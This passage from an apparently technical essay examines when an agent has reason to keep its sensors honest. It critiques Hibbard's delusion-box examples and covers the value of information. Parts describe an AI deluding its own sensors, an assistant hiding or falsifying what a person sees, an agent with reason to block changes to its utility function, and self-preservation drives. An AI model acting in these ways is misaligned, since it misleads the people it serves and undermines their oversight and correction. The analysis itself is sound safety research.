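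The update rules give a different figure for the agent that can see. In Hibbard's framework, the agent sends $a_t$ before it receives $o_t$, and the switch requires this order because $b_t$ determines what $o_t$ shows. When the agent chooses $a_t$, its latest observation is $o_{t-1}$, which equals $s_{t-1}$. Since $r_t$ also equals $s_{t-1}$, the agent scores 1.0 by repeating what its first sensor last showed. Errors don't lower its score, because it sees each new value of $s$, erroneous or not, before it has to match it. Receiving $o_t$ before making the guess wouldn't change the score, since the agent would still have seen $s_{t-1}$.

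The agent would score 0.99 if it lost the first sensor and kept the second. The second sensor shows each value of $s$ two steps late, so the agent would have to calculate $s_{t-1}$ from the two values before it, and would be wrong whenever an error occurred at step $t-1$. The score would also be 0.99 if the agent had to match $s_t$ instead of $r_t$.

The blind agent's long-run figure of 0.5 is correct. Over a long period, all eight configurations are equally common, so $r$ is 1 half the time, and an agent that has lost track of the cycle cannot do better than chance.

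The corrected figure makes Hibbard's proposition slightly stronger. If the agent turns the switch on for one step and then looks again, one of its guesses is 99% likely to be right instead of certain. Nothing it sees later can improve a guess it has already made, so leaving the switch off is strictly better at every step, not just in the long run.

### How the cost of blindness builds up

The drop from 1.0 to 0.5 is gradual. If the agent knows all three bits when it turns the switch on, it can still apply the rules to guess what $r$ would be if no errors had occurred. An error flips a value of $s$, and the flip spreads to later values by the same rule that generates the bits. The effect of an error therefore follows the column for $s$ in the table above. It flips the current value of $s$, leaves the next one unchanged, flips the three after that, leaves two unchanged, and then repeats. For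 any given guess, only four out of every seven past errors would affect whether it is correct.

Two flips cancel out, so the guess is wrong only if an odd number of the errors that matter have occurred. Cryptographers use a formula for this called the piling-up lemma. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, give it for $k$ independent errors that each occur with probability $\eta$. The probability of an odd number is

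$$\frac{1 - (1-2\eta)^k}{2}$$

To see why, score a right guess as $+1$ and a wrong one as $-1$. With one possible error, the average score is $0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98$. Each further independent error multiplies this average by 0.98, so with $n$ possible errors it is $0.98^n$. The probability that the guess is right is therefore

$$\frac{1 + 0.98^n}{2}$$

Here $n$ counts the missed steps at which an error would still affect the guess. Applying the formula to Hibbard's world gives the following results, which are not in his own account:

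| Blind steps in a row | Errors that would matter ($n$) | Probability that the next guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.96 |
| 14 | 8 | 0.93 |
| 35 | 20 | 0.83 |
| 70 | 40 | 0.72 |
| 140 | 80 | 0.60 |
| 700 | 400 | 0.50 |

The agent loses half its advantage over chance after about 60 blind steps. It recovers much faster, since one look at the world makes its next guess certain again and two looks in a row reveal all three bits.

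The slow decline matters because the agent discounts the future. If it goes blind permanently, it can expect a weighted average of about 0.94 over the affected guesses with a discount factor of 0.9, or about 0.73 with a factor of 0.99, compared with 1.0 if it keeps looking. The 0.5 figure is a long-run average, so an impatient agent has a much weaker motive to keep its sensors working than that figure suggests.

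### When nothing can go wrong

If the probability of an error is zero, the formula gives 1 however long the agent has been blind. The agent learns all three bits from two steps of observation and can then calculate every future value. Turning the switch on doesn't reduce its utility, so it no longer has any reason to keep its sensors working.

Hibbard himself writes that once the agent has an accurate model of a deterministic environment, its utility function gives no extra value to continued observation. For this to hold, the agent must also know the current state, since it can't tell from the rules alone where in the cycle the world is. In the book, Hibbard replies that our universe is fundamentally stochastic, so an agent can never learn to predict it perfectly.

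But the agent decides using its model, and the model can be deterministic even if the world isn't. Suppose training includes 100 steps on which an error could occur. The probability that none does is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. In that case, a program that models no errors would give the history a probability of 1, while the true program would give it only 0.37 and would also be longer. The agent would choose the first program and conclude that blinding its sensors loses no utility. If it then turned the switch on, it would never see the error that would prove it wrong. With 1,000 such steps, the probability of no errors falls to about 1 in 23,000, so the sufficiently long training period that Hibbard requires makes this mistake unlikely. He gives no rule for how long training must be when the important chance events are rare.

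### A bit that has to be predicted

In the second world, the utility function refers to a bit that the agent's only sensor does show, but the agent has to commit itself in advance. There are again three bits:

$$s_t = \begin{cases} s_{t-1} & \text{if } r_{t-1} = 1 \text{ or } v_{t-1} = 1 \\ \text{a fair coin toss} & \text{if both are } 0 \end{cases} \qquad r_t = 1 - r_{t-1} \qquad v_t = r_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1}$$

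The bits $r$ and $v$ form a counter, with the pair $(r,v)$ cycling through $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, so the world redraws $s$ every fourth step and keeps it fixed in between. The sensor shows $s$ when the switch is off and the agent's own choice, $c$, when it is on. Utility is 1 when the guess from the previous step matches the current bit ($a_{t-1} = s_t$).

Hibbard reasons that the agent can predict $s$ accurately on three steps out of four and has an even chance of being right on the fourth. Its long-run score is then $\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.875$, compared with 0.5 if it keeps the switch on.

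In this world the order of action and observation does affect the score. The agent sends $a_{t-1}$ before it receives $o_{t-1}$, so the last value it has seen is $s_{t-2}$, and it has to predict two steps ahead. If we call the step with the redraw step 1, its chances of guessing correctly are:

| Guess made at | Bit to match | Action before observation | Observation before action |
|---|---|---|---|
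| step 1 | step 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| step 2 | step 3 | 1 | 1 |
| step 3 | step 4 | 1 | 1 |
| step 4 | next step 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.875 |

If events happen in the order that Hibbard's paper sets out, the agent scores 0.75. His figure of 0.875 would be right if the agent could observe before guessing, or if its guess had to match $s$ at the same step instead of the next one. Permanent blindness still lowers utility, but by 0.25 instead of 0.375.

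The agent can be blind on three steps out of four and still score 0.75. The observation at step 1 shows the new value of $s$, which stays the same until the next redraw, so the agent already knows what it would see at steps 2, 3 and 4. It also knows when to look, because the counter never makes an error and the agent can keep count with the switch on.

But the score depends heavily on when the agent looks. If it looks only at step 2 of each cycle, its score falls to 0.625. If it looks only at step 3 or only at step 4, it scores 0.5, the same as if it never looked, because by the time it can use the observation, its next guess is about a bit the world hasn't drawn yet.

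Hibbard compares keeping the switch on with being able to monitor $s$, and his conclusion holds for that comparison. It doesn't imply that the agent leaves the switch off at every step. At steps 2, 3 and 4, an agent that looked in step 1 gets the same expected utility whether the switch is on or off, and the value equations don't determine which it chooses. It could turn the switch on at those steps and show itself anything.

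This also limits how much Hibbard's point about physics can establish. The second world is stochastic, yet most observations in it are worthless to an agent that looks at the right time. An observation is useful only if chance has changed something that affects the score since the agent last looked, and the agent learns of the change in time to act on it. A deterministic world could also be so complicated that the agent's best model of it still contained chance, which would give the agent the same kind of reason to observe as in the first world.

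### Why the agent's guess has to be about the world

In the second world, whether altering the sensor reading costs utility depends on which variable the utility function refers to. Its specification mentions the environment variable that the agent observes, which Hibbard intends to match $s$ in the learned model. The agent can tell $s$ from the sensor reading $o$ because, if it briefly turns the switch on and changes the reading, the old value returns when the switch is off again. If the specification matched $o$ instead, the agent could turn the switch on at every step and set $c_t$ equal to its previous guess. It would then score 1.0 while being right about $s$ only half the time.

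The delusion box therefore raises the score from 0.75 to 1.0 if utility depends on the reading, and lowers it to 0.5 if utility depends on the bit. The world, the sensor and the switch are the same in both cases. Hibbard adds that the agent needs the record of its actions, because without it the agent couldn't take its own blindness into account when judging possible futures.

### From two examples to a general claim

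Hibbard names the lack of a general proof as a limitation of the 2012 paper, but in his book he argues more broadly that agents with model-based utility functions won't reduce their ability to observe, because they will calculate that observing less makes them worse at predicting and therefore worse at choosing actions. His general reason, taken from the first example, is that to maximise utility, an agent has to "sharpen the probabilities" it assigns to hidden states.

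The second world is already an exception to this claim if the claim is meant to cover every step. A small change to the first world produces a more serious exception. Suppose utility is 1 whenever $r$ is 1, whatever the agent guesses. Seeing the world still makes the agent's probabilities more accurate, since it then knows $r$ for certain at every step. But the agent can't influence $r$, which is 1 half the time, so its long-run average utility is 0.5 whether the switch is on or off. It therefore has no reason to look, even though its utility function is still model-based and the world is still stochastic.

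Sharper probabilities help in Hibbard's examples because the agent can adjust its guess to fit them. Without this guess, the agent would have no motive to avoid the delusion box, although Hibbard included it only to define the utility function and says it is unrelated to the box.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* calls Hibbard's argument convincing and gives a simple formal version of it for utility functions that ignore the condition of the sensors. In its one-step setting, though, such an agent neither gains nor loses by deluding itself. The paper also points out that altering a signal can never make it more informative. No choice of $c$ and $d$ can therefore help the agent guess better than an accurate reading would. To show that the agent is worse off with the switch on, one must also show that the missing observation would have led it to act differently and do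 better.

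## When an observation is worth having

The value of information is the gain in expected utility from choosing an action after an observation instead of before it. A single agent never expects to lose utility by observing if the act of observing doesn't itself reduce utility and the agent can ignore what it sees. But it may expect to gain nothing, and then its utility function gives it no reason to keep the sensor working.

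### Why free information cannot hurt

Suppose an agent has to choose an action $a$ without knowing what state the world is in. It can choose now, or it can first make an observation with possible results $e$. We write $EU(a)$ for the expected utility of an action given what the agent believes now, and $EU(a \mid e)$ for its expected utility given what the agent would believe after seeing $e$. The proof has four steps:

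1. Let $a^*$ be the best action without the observation, so that choosing now is worth $EU(a^*)$.
2. Whatever the agent sees, it can still take $a^*$. The best action after seeing $e$ is therefore worth at least $EU(a^* \mid e)$.
3. Averaged over the possible results, choosing after the observation is worth at least $\sum_e P(e)\,EU(a^* \mid e)$.
4. This sum equals $EU(a^*)$, because the beliefs the agent might hold after looking, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the beliefs it holds now.

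In one line,

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a \mid e)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_e P(e)\,EU(a \mid e).$$

The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Their difference is the value of information, which is positive exactly when the agent might see something that would make $a^*$ no longer the best choice.

Philosophers usually credit the theorem to I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) traces it to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson and adds that Frank Ramsey knew the result but never published it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) argues that later writers neglected her paper. Economists tend to cite David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments from the early 1950s, and researchers who use influence diagrams credit Ronald Howard, who defined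 the value of information in 1966. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the theorem to evidence that the agent does not accept as certain.

The theorem concerns expected utility, so a true observation can still leave the agent worse off. In Pettigrew's example, someone considers sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 in any weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so they plan to stay in. If they learn that it isn't raining, the average for going out rises to 10, so they go out. If it is windy, they then get 6 instead of 8. But checking for rain gains them 6 when it is sunny, loses them 2 when it is windy and changes nothing when it rains, so on average it is worth about 1.33.

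### A sensor that never changes the guess

Suppose the world is in state A with probability 0.7 and otherwise in state B, and the agent earns 1 for guessing the state correctly. Without a sensor, it guesses A and expects to earn 0.7. We then give it a sensor whose accuracy, the probability that it shows the correct state, is the same in both states.

| Accuracy | Probability of A after reading A | Probability of A after reading B | Best guess after reading B | Expected score | Value of the sensor |
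|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.61 | A | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.37 | B | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0 | B | 1.00 | 0.30 |

If the sensor's accuracy is 0.6, the probability that the state is A and the sensor reads B is $0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.28$, and the probability that the state is B and the sensor reads B is $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$. The agent should still guess A after a reading of B, so it makes the same guess whatever the sensor shows. If the accuracy is 0.8, the two probabilities are 0.14 and 0.24, and the agent should switch to B. The sensor becomes useful once its accuracy exceeds 0.7, which is how often the agent is right without it.

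A sensor can be worth keeping even if a single reading from it is worthless. Suppose the agent can take several independent readings from the 0.6 sensor before it guesses. Two readings of B don't change the guess, because A is still slightly more probable (0.112 against 0.108). Three readings of B do change it, because B is then more probable (0.0648 against 0.0448), so three free readings are together worth the difference, 0.02. An agent that considered only the next reading would never take the first one. The value equations avoid this mistake if they cover enough future steps, because they include what the agent could do after later readings.

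Blackwell's comparison applies when an agent doesn't yet know what decisions it will face. One sensor is at least as informative as another if an agent with only the first could imitate the second by adding noise, without knowing the state. For example, flipping a random third of the 0.8 sensor's readings produces readings with an accuracy of 0.6. An agent with the better sensor can therefore do anything it could do with the worse one, so the better sensor is worth at least as much in every decision. The delusion box is an extreme case, because turning the switch on replaces an informative signal with one that the agent could have generated without looking.

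All these values depend on the agent's model of its sensor. Suppose the agent believes that the 0.6 sensor has an accuracy of 0.8. It expects to gain 0.10 by following the readings, so it has a motive to look. But the readings are right only 60% of the time, so following them actually loses it 0.10.

Pettigrew describes a less obvious error of this kind. The numbers 1 to 4 are arranged in a ring, and one of them is the true number. An agent can bet on odd or even, winning 4 if it is right and losing 6 if it is wrong. At first it considers odd and even equally likely, so it declines to bet. It then receives a report listing three neighbouring numbers, one of which is the true number. The true number is always the middle one. If it is 1, the report is "4, 1 or 2", so the agent puts the probability of an even number at two thirds, bets on even and loses 6. The agent also loses if any other number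 is the true one. If it had taken into account how the report was produced, it would have known the true number, because it receives "4, 1 or 2" only when that number is 1.

### Sharper beliefs and better choices

Hibbard's claim that an agent must sharpen its probabilities to maximise utility failed in the variant of his first world where the guess added no utility. More generally, if the utility of each hidden state is fixed and no action depends on what the agent sees, sharpening the probabilities does not change expected utility on average.

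If the agent in the sensor example instead earns 1 whenever the state is A, whatever it guesses, it expects 0.7 without a sensor. With a perfect sensor, it learns 70% of the time that the state is A and expects 1, and learns 30% of the time that the state is B and expects 0. The average is still 0.7, even though the agent's beliefs are much more accurate. By the fourth step of the proof, no sensor changes the agent's average expected utility when the utilities are fixed.

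A graph of expected utility against the probability of A shows where the benefit comes from. If the agent can't respond, the graph is a straight line. An observation moves the agent's belief to one of several possible later beliefs, whose average is the present belief. On a straight line, the average expected utility at those later beliefs equals the expected utility at the present one, so the agent gains nothing by observing. If the agent can guess, each of the two guesses has its own line and the agent chooses the higher one, so the graph is a V with its lowest point at 0.5. When the possible later beliefs fall on opposite sides of 0.5, their average expected utility is higher than that of the present guess. The 0.8 sensor moves the belief from 0.7 to either 0.90 or 0.37, which are on opposite sides of 0.5. The 0.6 sensor moves it to 0.78 or 0.61, which are on the same side, so the agent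 gains nothing.

An agent therefore has a motive to observe only if it is still uncertain about something and the observation could change a decision it has to make. It has no such uncertainty in a deterministic world that it fully understands.

An agent in a complicated world has many decisions to make, and a camera is useful if it might improve even one of them. A permanently useless camera is therefore probably much rarer than a single useless reading. The motive to keep the camera may still be small, since the theorem sets no minimum above zero.

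### Reading the value of an observation off a diagram

Calculating the value of information requires exact probabilities, which designers rarely have. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues studied how much can be learned from the structure of a decision problem without those probabilities. They draw the problem as a causal influence diagram, which has arrows from causes to effects and separate kinds of node for decisions, utilities and everything else. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. An earlier preprint, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), used the term "observation incentive" for cases where a variable has positive value of information.

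To test a variable $X$ that the decision doesn't affect, we add an arrow from $X$ to the decision if there isn't one already. We then consider only the utilities that the decision can affect and look for an open path from $X$ to one of them, holding fixed the decision and everything else the agent observes. Two rules determine whether a path is open:

- A known variable blocks a path that runs through it in one direction, or that branches out from it as a common cause.
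- Where two arrows on the path meet head to head, the path is blocked unless the agent knows the variable they point to or one of its effects.

If every path is blocked, observing $X$ is worthless whatever the probabilities and utilities are. If a path is open, some choice of probabilities and utilities makes the observation valuable, so no test that uses only the diagram could rule out more observations. Earlier researchers had proved the first half, and Everitt and colleagues gave the first correct proof of the second.

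In the guessing example, the state has one arrow to the sensor reading and another to the utility, and the guess also has an arrow to the utility. The path from the reading through the state to the utility is open because the agent doesn't know the state. If the agent already saw the state directly, the path would be blocked and a second sensor couldn't help. In the version where the guess doesn't matter, the decision affects no utility, so the test rules out any value of information without a calculation, even if the reading would sharpen the agent's beliefs.

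*Agent Incentives* gives the example of a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. In the hypothetical diagram, race affects which school someone attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and that affects their grade. Gender has no effect on any of these. The model is given the school and the gender, but only the school is worth observing. Race would add nothing as long as the model has the school, because the school blocks the path from race to the grade. If the designers remove the school from the model's inputs, the path opens and race becomes potentially worth observing. Whether a sensor is worth having therefore depends on what else the agent can observe.

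The test can show that a sensor is worthless, but not that it is valuable. The 0.6 and 0.8 sensors have the same diagram, but only one of them improves the guess. The version in *Agent Incentives* also covers only a single decision, whereas Hibbard's agents make a decision at every step. One workaround is to replace the later decisions with fixed rules. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends the test to several decisions, provided that, roughly, the agent can optimise them one after another. Its procedure removes useless observations repeatedly, because removing one can make another useless.

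*Agent Incentives* also connects the motive to observe with the motive to control a sensor. A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by setting it, sometimes only because setting it would give the agent more useful information. If the agent in the guessing example could raise a sensor's accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8, that control would be worth 0.10, even though the sensor affects only what the agent knows when it guesses.

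### When looking has a price

An agent should make an observation only if it is worth more than what the agent gives up to make it. That can be energy, time, wear on the sensor, or the other things the agent could have done while it was looking. The 0.8 sensor is worth using if the agent gives up less than 0.10 to use it. In Hibbard's first world, skipping one look lowers the chance of one correct guess from 1 to 0.99, so an agent that gives up more than 0.01 for each look should skip at least one.

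Sometimes knowing the result makes you worse off. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz imagines choosing between a crime novel and a biography. You prefer the novel for its suspense, but you can first read a summary that names the villain. Once you had read it, you would prefer the biography, so you do better to skip the summary. The proof of Good's theorem assumes that looking leaves the utility of each action unchanged, and here it doesn't. A comment on Schwarz's post suggests counting the novel read with and without knowing the ending as two different acts. On that description, reading the summary has a drawback of its own, because it takes away the option of reading the novel without knowing the ending.

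Another possible drawback of an observation is that the information is hard to use. The second step of the proof requires an agent that can ignore what it sees and still choose as well as before. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person can't do this. The person must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0 and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary shows only which setting is better, while the full manual also shows how much better it is.

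Emmons and colleagues assume that people make mistakes more often when less is at stake. In their model, the odds of choosing the right setting are $e^{d}$ to 1, where $d$ is the expected difference in utility. After reading the summary, the person expects a difference of 4 and chooses correctly about 98% of the time, for an average utility of 3.93. After reading the manual, they choose correctly 99.9% of the time when the difference is 7 but only 73% of the time when it is 1, for an average utility of 3.86. Both documents identify the better setting, so the extra information can only affect how carefully the person chooses. A perfectly rational agent would average 4 with either document.

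### When others react to what the agent knows

The theorem is about a single agent. If someone else changes their behaviour because the agent can observe, the agent may do worse. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, construct a game in which a defender and an attacker choose at the same time. The world is in one of two equally likely states. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, and the attacker chooses left or right. The first number in each cell is the defender's payoff and the second is the attacker's.

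| Defender | Attacker chooses left | Attacker chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without information, the defender declines to guess, because a wrong guess would lower her payoff so much. The attacker's best response is to play right, and the defender gets 3. Now suppose an AI adviser privately tells her the state. A correct guess gives her 1 more than declining, whatever the attacker does, so she guesses. But the attacker knows about the adviser, expects her to guess and plays left. The defender gets 2 instead of 3, although she has better information and uses it perfectly.

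If the attacker didn't know about the adviser, he would still choose right, and the defender would get 4. The harm comes entirely from his knowing that she can see. An agent in her position might have reason to disable a sensor if it could do so visibly and irreversibly. If the attacker thought she might secretly turn the sensor back on, he would still choose left.

Mattsson and colleagues also describe a game in which the adviser can only speak publicly. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who doesn't know which launches a minor attack that leaves her with a payoff of 2. An adviser who sees that she is strong will reveal it, because the attacker then leaves her alone and she gets 3. The attacker therefore infers from silence that she is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves her with −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The adviser would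 do better to commit in advance to staying silent, but without that commitment, it has reason to speak whenever she is strong.

Predictors can have a similar effect. In one of Schwarz's examples, you choose between a black box and a white box, and can first look out of the window to check for rain. If a reliable predictor foresaw that you would look, she put \$1 in the black box. Otherwise, she put \$2 in the white box. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box, which you currently expect to contain \$1. If you do look, you become confident that she foresaw it and take the black box, which you currently expect to contain \$0.50. The weather has nothing to do with the boxes, but looking changes your choice because it is evidence about the prediction, and by your present beliefs the new choice is worse.

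Schwarz assumes here that an agent follows causal decision theory, which evaluates actions by what they bring about. Pettigrew notes that Brian Skyrms had already shown that the theorem also fails for evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what the agent would expect on learning that it had taken that action. An agent's motive to observe can therefore depend on its decision theory as well as its utility function.

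### Hiding information from a partner

An agent can restrict observation even without competing interests. Emmons and colleagues study assistance games, in which a person and an AI assistant want the same outcome but only the person knows exactly what that outcome is. Each sees only part of the world. The assistant interferes with the person's observations if it takes an action that gives the person a less informative signal, in Blackwell's sense, than another action that would have had the same effect on everything else.

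In the simplest case, the assistant has reason to let the person observe more. Suppose it tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for general computing on graphics processors, on a machine that keeps no logs, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without logs, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the person skips it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a successful installation, which raises the expected value to 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never has to interfere with the person's observations to act optimally.

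An assistant with private information may have to hide observations from the person it is helping. Suppose the person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with the other software. If it can't send a message but can remove versions from the list, its best option is to hide the incompatible ones so that the person picks a version that works. Each removal, taken on its own, makes the list less informative about what is available.

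This only appears to contradict the theorem, because a person who knows the assistant's rule learns from the shortened list which versions are compatible, and they couldn't have learned that from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that if we judge informativeness by the assistant's whole policy instead of by single actions, there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference. A free and unlimited channel from the assistant to the person also removes the need to interfere with single observations, though they point out that real messages take time to read and can be misunderstood.

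The assistant may also change what the person sees to learn from their choices. In another example, the person chooses between two computers that are both built for ordinary processing. The assistant wants to know whether they would prefer one built around graphics processors, so it makes one of the two appear to be built that way. The person's choice then reveals a preference that an accurate display wouldn't have revealed. The two could avoid this deception by agreeing on a code, or the person could tell the assistant which kind they prefer.

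Emmons and colleagues simulated the conflict between these effects with five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers. The person saw one number for every product, and the assistant saw the other number for some of them. The assistant could hide products, which steered the person's choice but also removed what the person knew about the hidden products. When the assistant had no private numbers, hiding anything lowered the average result over 30,000 trials. When it had more private numbers, it did best by hiding more products, up to a limit. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding as many products as it could, in effect making the choice itself.

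These results concern a partner's sensors rather than the agent's own. They matter for Hibbard's argument because they show that valuing the real state of the world isn't enough to make an agent protect everyone's view of it. The assistant in the CUDA example wants exactly what the person wants and has no wish to delude anyone, but it still removes true information from the screen.

### When preferences change

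The proof also assumes that the agent will have the same utility function when it acts on the information as when it decides whether to look. Schwarz states this as an assumption that the agent's basic desires stay fixed. If they change, better information can help the agent's later self do what its present self doesn't want.

Suppose the agent in the guessing example wants to guess correctly, but knows that before it guesses, someone will replace its utility function with one that rewards wrong guesses. Without a sensor, its later self will guess B, the less likely answer, and be right 30% of the time. With a perfect sensor, it will always guess wrong. By its present utility function, the agent therefore loses 0.3 if it leaves the sensor on, so it has reason to turn the sensor off. It would have even more reason to prevent the change of utility function, if it could.

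An agent's weighting of time can also change while its utility function stays the same. Geometric discounting avoids this because the relative weight of two future steps stays constant as they approach. But if an agent counts only the next hundred steps, and this limit moves forward with it, the hundred-and-first step doesn't count today but will tomorrow. Tomorrow, the agent might use an observation to give up utility at a step that counts today in exchange for more at the hundred-and-first. Today, it may therefore prefer not to learn of that opportunity later.

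### Information valued for its own sake

Some agents seek information as a goal in itself, so they have reason to keep observing even when what they see could not affect any decision or improve any other outcome. Examples are Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, which gains utility from improbable histories, and Hibbard's agent while it uses its training utility function, before its model is ready.

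A designer can also reward an agent directly for certainty. Let $p$ be the agent's probability for state A and $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ its reward, which is 1 when it is certain and 0.5 when it thinks both states equally likely. At $p = 0.7$ the reward is 0.58. After a reading from the 0.6 sensor, the average reward rises to about 0.594. The sensor that was worthless for guessing is now worth about 0.014, because the reward curves upwards everywhere, so any spread in later beliefs raises the average. Pettigrew presents a related theorem by Graham Oddie that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of one's beliefs.

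Not every reward that depends on beliefs has this effect. The diamond collector described earlier is rewarded for the number of diamonds it believes it has delivered, averaged over the states it considers possible. This reward is linear in the probabilities, so the agent values observation only as far as observing helps it deliver diamonds. A reward that curves downwards would make the agent avoid information, much as the reader of the crime novel does.

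A reward for certainty has its own drawback, because the agent can become certain by making the world simpler. An agent that looked after Hibbard's dogs and was rewarded only for knowing where they are could shut them in a cage. It would then not have to watch them, and its reward wouldn't depend on whether they were happy. An agent that values the dogs' happiness has a reason to find out where they are and a reason not to lock them up.

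Active inference, a theory of perception and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, raises a similar difficulty. In its simplest form, an agent acts to reduce surprise, which is high when its observations are improbable under its model. Critics object that such an agent would look for a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing in the room would surprise it. This objection is known as the dark-room problem. The prediction-seeking agent does much the same when it programs the delusion box to produce regular observations, which are easy to predict.

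The usual reply is that an animal's model includes expectations about its own condition, such as being fed and warm, so starving in a dark room would be very surprising. These expectations then serve as a utility function. Later versions of the theory give the agent a separate reason to explore. In these versions, a plan's score is the sum of how well the expected observations match the preferred ones and how much the agent expects to learn about hidden states. A reading from the 0.6 sensor would add about 0.024 bits to the second term, even though it could never change the guess.

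The two terms can favour opposite uses of a delusion box. If the agent's preferences concern observations, the first term favours turning the box on, because the box can supply the observations the agent prefers. The second term favours turning it off for as long as the agent expects to learn something from the world. The agent's choice depends on how strong its preferences are and how much there is left to learn.

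## Capacity to act, resources and additional sensors

An agent that values the state of the world can benefit from an observation only through what it does next, so the value of a sensor depends on the agent's actuators. Suppose the agent in the guessing example, which starts out 70% confident that the state is A, has an actuator that sometimes fails. Its guess takes effect with probability $q$, and otherwise a default guess of A stands. Without a sensor, the agent guesses A anyway and scores 0.7 whatever $q$ is. With the 0.8 sensor, it scores 0.8 when its guess takes effect and 0.7 when it doesn't, so its expected score is

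$$0.8q + 0.7(1-q) = 0.7 + 0.10q.$$

The sensor is therefore worth $0.10q$. By the same reasoning, a perfect sensor is worth $0.30q$.

| Sensor | Score at $q=0$ | Score at $q=0.5$ | Score at $q=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| accuracy 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| perfect | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Raising $q$ from 0.5 to 1 gains nothing for a blind agent, 0.05 for an agent with the 0.8 sensor, and 0.15 for an agent with a perfect sensor. In this example, sight and action are therefore what economists call complements, meaning that having more of one makes the other more valuable.

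If the default guess were B, the sensor would still be worth $0.10q$, because what the agent sees makes no difference when its guess fails. But the actuator would now be useful even to a blind agent, which could replace a guess that is right 30% of the time with one that is right 70% of the time.

A powerful enough actuator can also make observation unnecessary. If the agent can pull a lever that sets the state to A, it can then guess A and score 1 without observing anything. A new action that scores 0.95 in either state has a weaker effect. After a reading from the 0.8 sensor, the agent is never more than about 90% confident of either state, so it always prefers the new action and the sensor becomes worthless. A perfect sensor would still add 0.05 to the expected score, down from 0.30. More capacity to act therefore strengthens the motive to observe when the right action depends on the state,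 and weakens it when one action works in every state.

### When another sensor pays

Now suppose that the guess always takes effect and the agent can add sensors that each have an accuracy of 0.8 and make errors independently.

| Number of sensors | Score if A and B start equally likely | Score if A starts at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
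| 4 | 0.896 | 0.927 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.942 |

If the agent starts at even odds, a second sensor doesn't improve its guesses. When the two sensors agree, the agent guesses what it would have guessed from the first alone, and when they disagree, it is back at even odds. A third sensor helps because it breaks the tie. If the agent instead starts with a probability of 0.7 for A, the second sensor helps too, because the agent can guess A when the sensors disagree.

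The agent should add sensors until the utility gained is less than the utility lost. Suppose the odds are even and each sensor reduces utility by 0.02 per decision, or 0.04 per pair. The second and third sensors together contribute 0.096, so they are worth adding. The fourth and fifth contribute 0.046, which is just enough, but the next pair contributes only 0.025. The agent therefore stops at five, whereas an agent that considered one sensor at a time would stop at one.

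A less reliable actuator reduces the number of sensors worth buying, since its reliability $q$ multiplies every gain. At $q=0.5$ the agent should buy three sensors, at $q=0.3$ one, and at $q=0.05$ none. If the agent can spread the cost of the same sensors over twenty decisions, each sensor costs 0.001 per decision and the agent should buy fifteen. The number grows slowly because each new pair adds less than the one before, but the gain never reaches zero. An agent whose utility function assigns no cost to sensors therefore has no reason to stop adding them.

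These figures assume independent errors, but three cameras behind the same dirty window may all be wrong at once. If the three cameras share a single reading half the time, they score 0.848 instead of 0.896. If they always share one, they are no better than one camera.

Hibbard's two worlds give less support for extending observation than for preserving it. In the first, the sensor that shows $s$ already gives the agent a perfect score, so the other sensor is useful only as a spare. In the second, extra sensors that showed the counter would be useless, but a faster sensor that showed the current bit before the agent guessed would help.

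### From basic drives to unintended actions

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems built for very different purposes would tend to protect themselves, keep their utility functions intact and acquire resources, tendencies he called "basic AI drives". Nick Bostrom generalised the claim in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many different agents are likely to pursue them. His list consists of self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources, with no separate entry for sensors.

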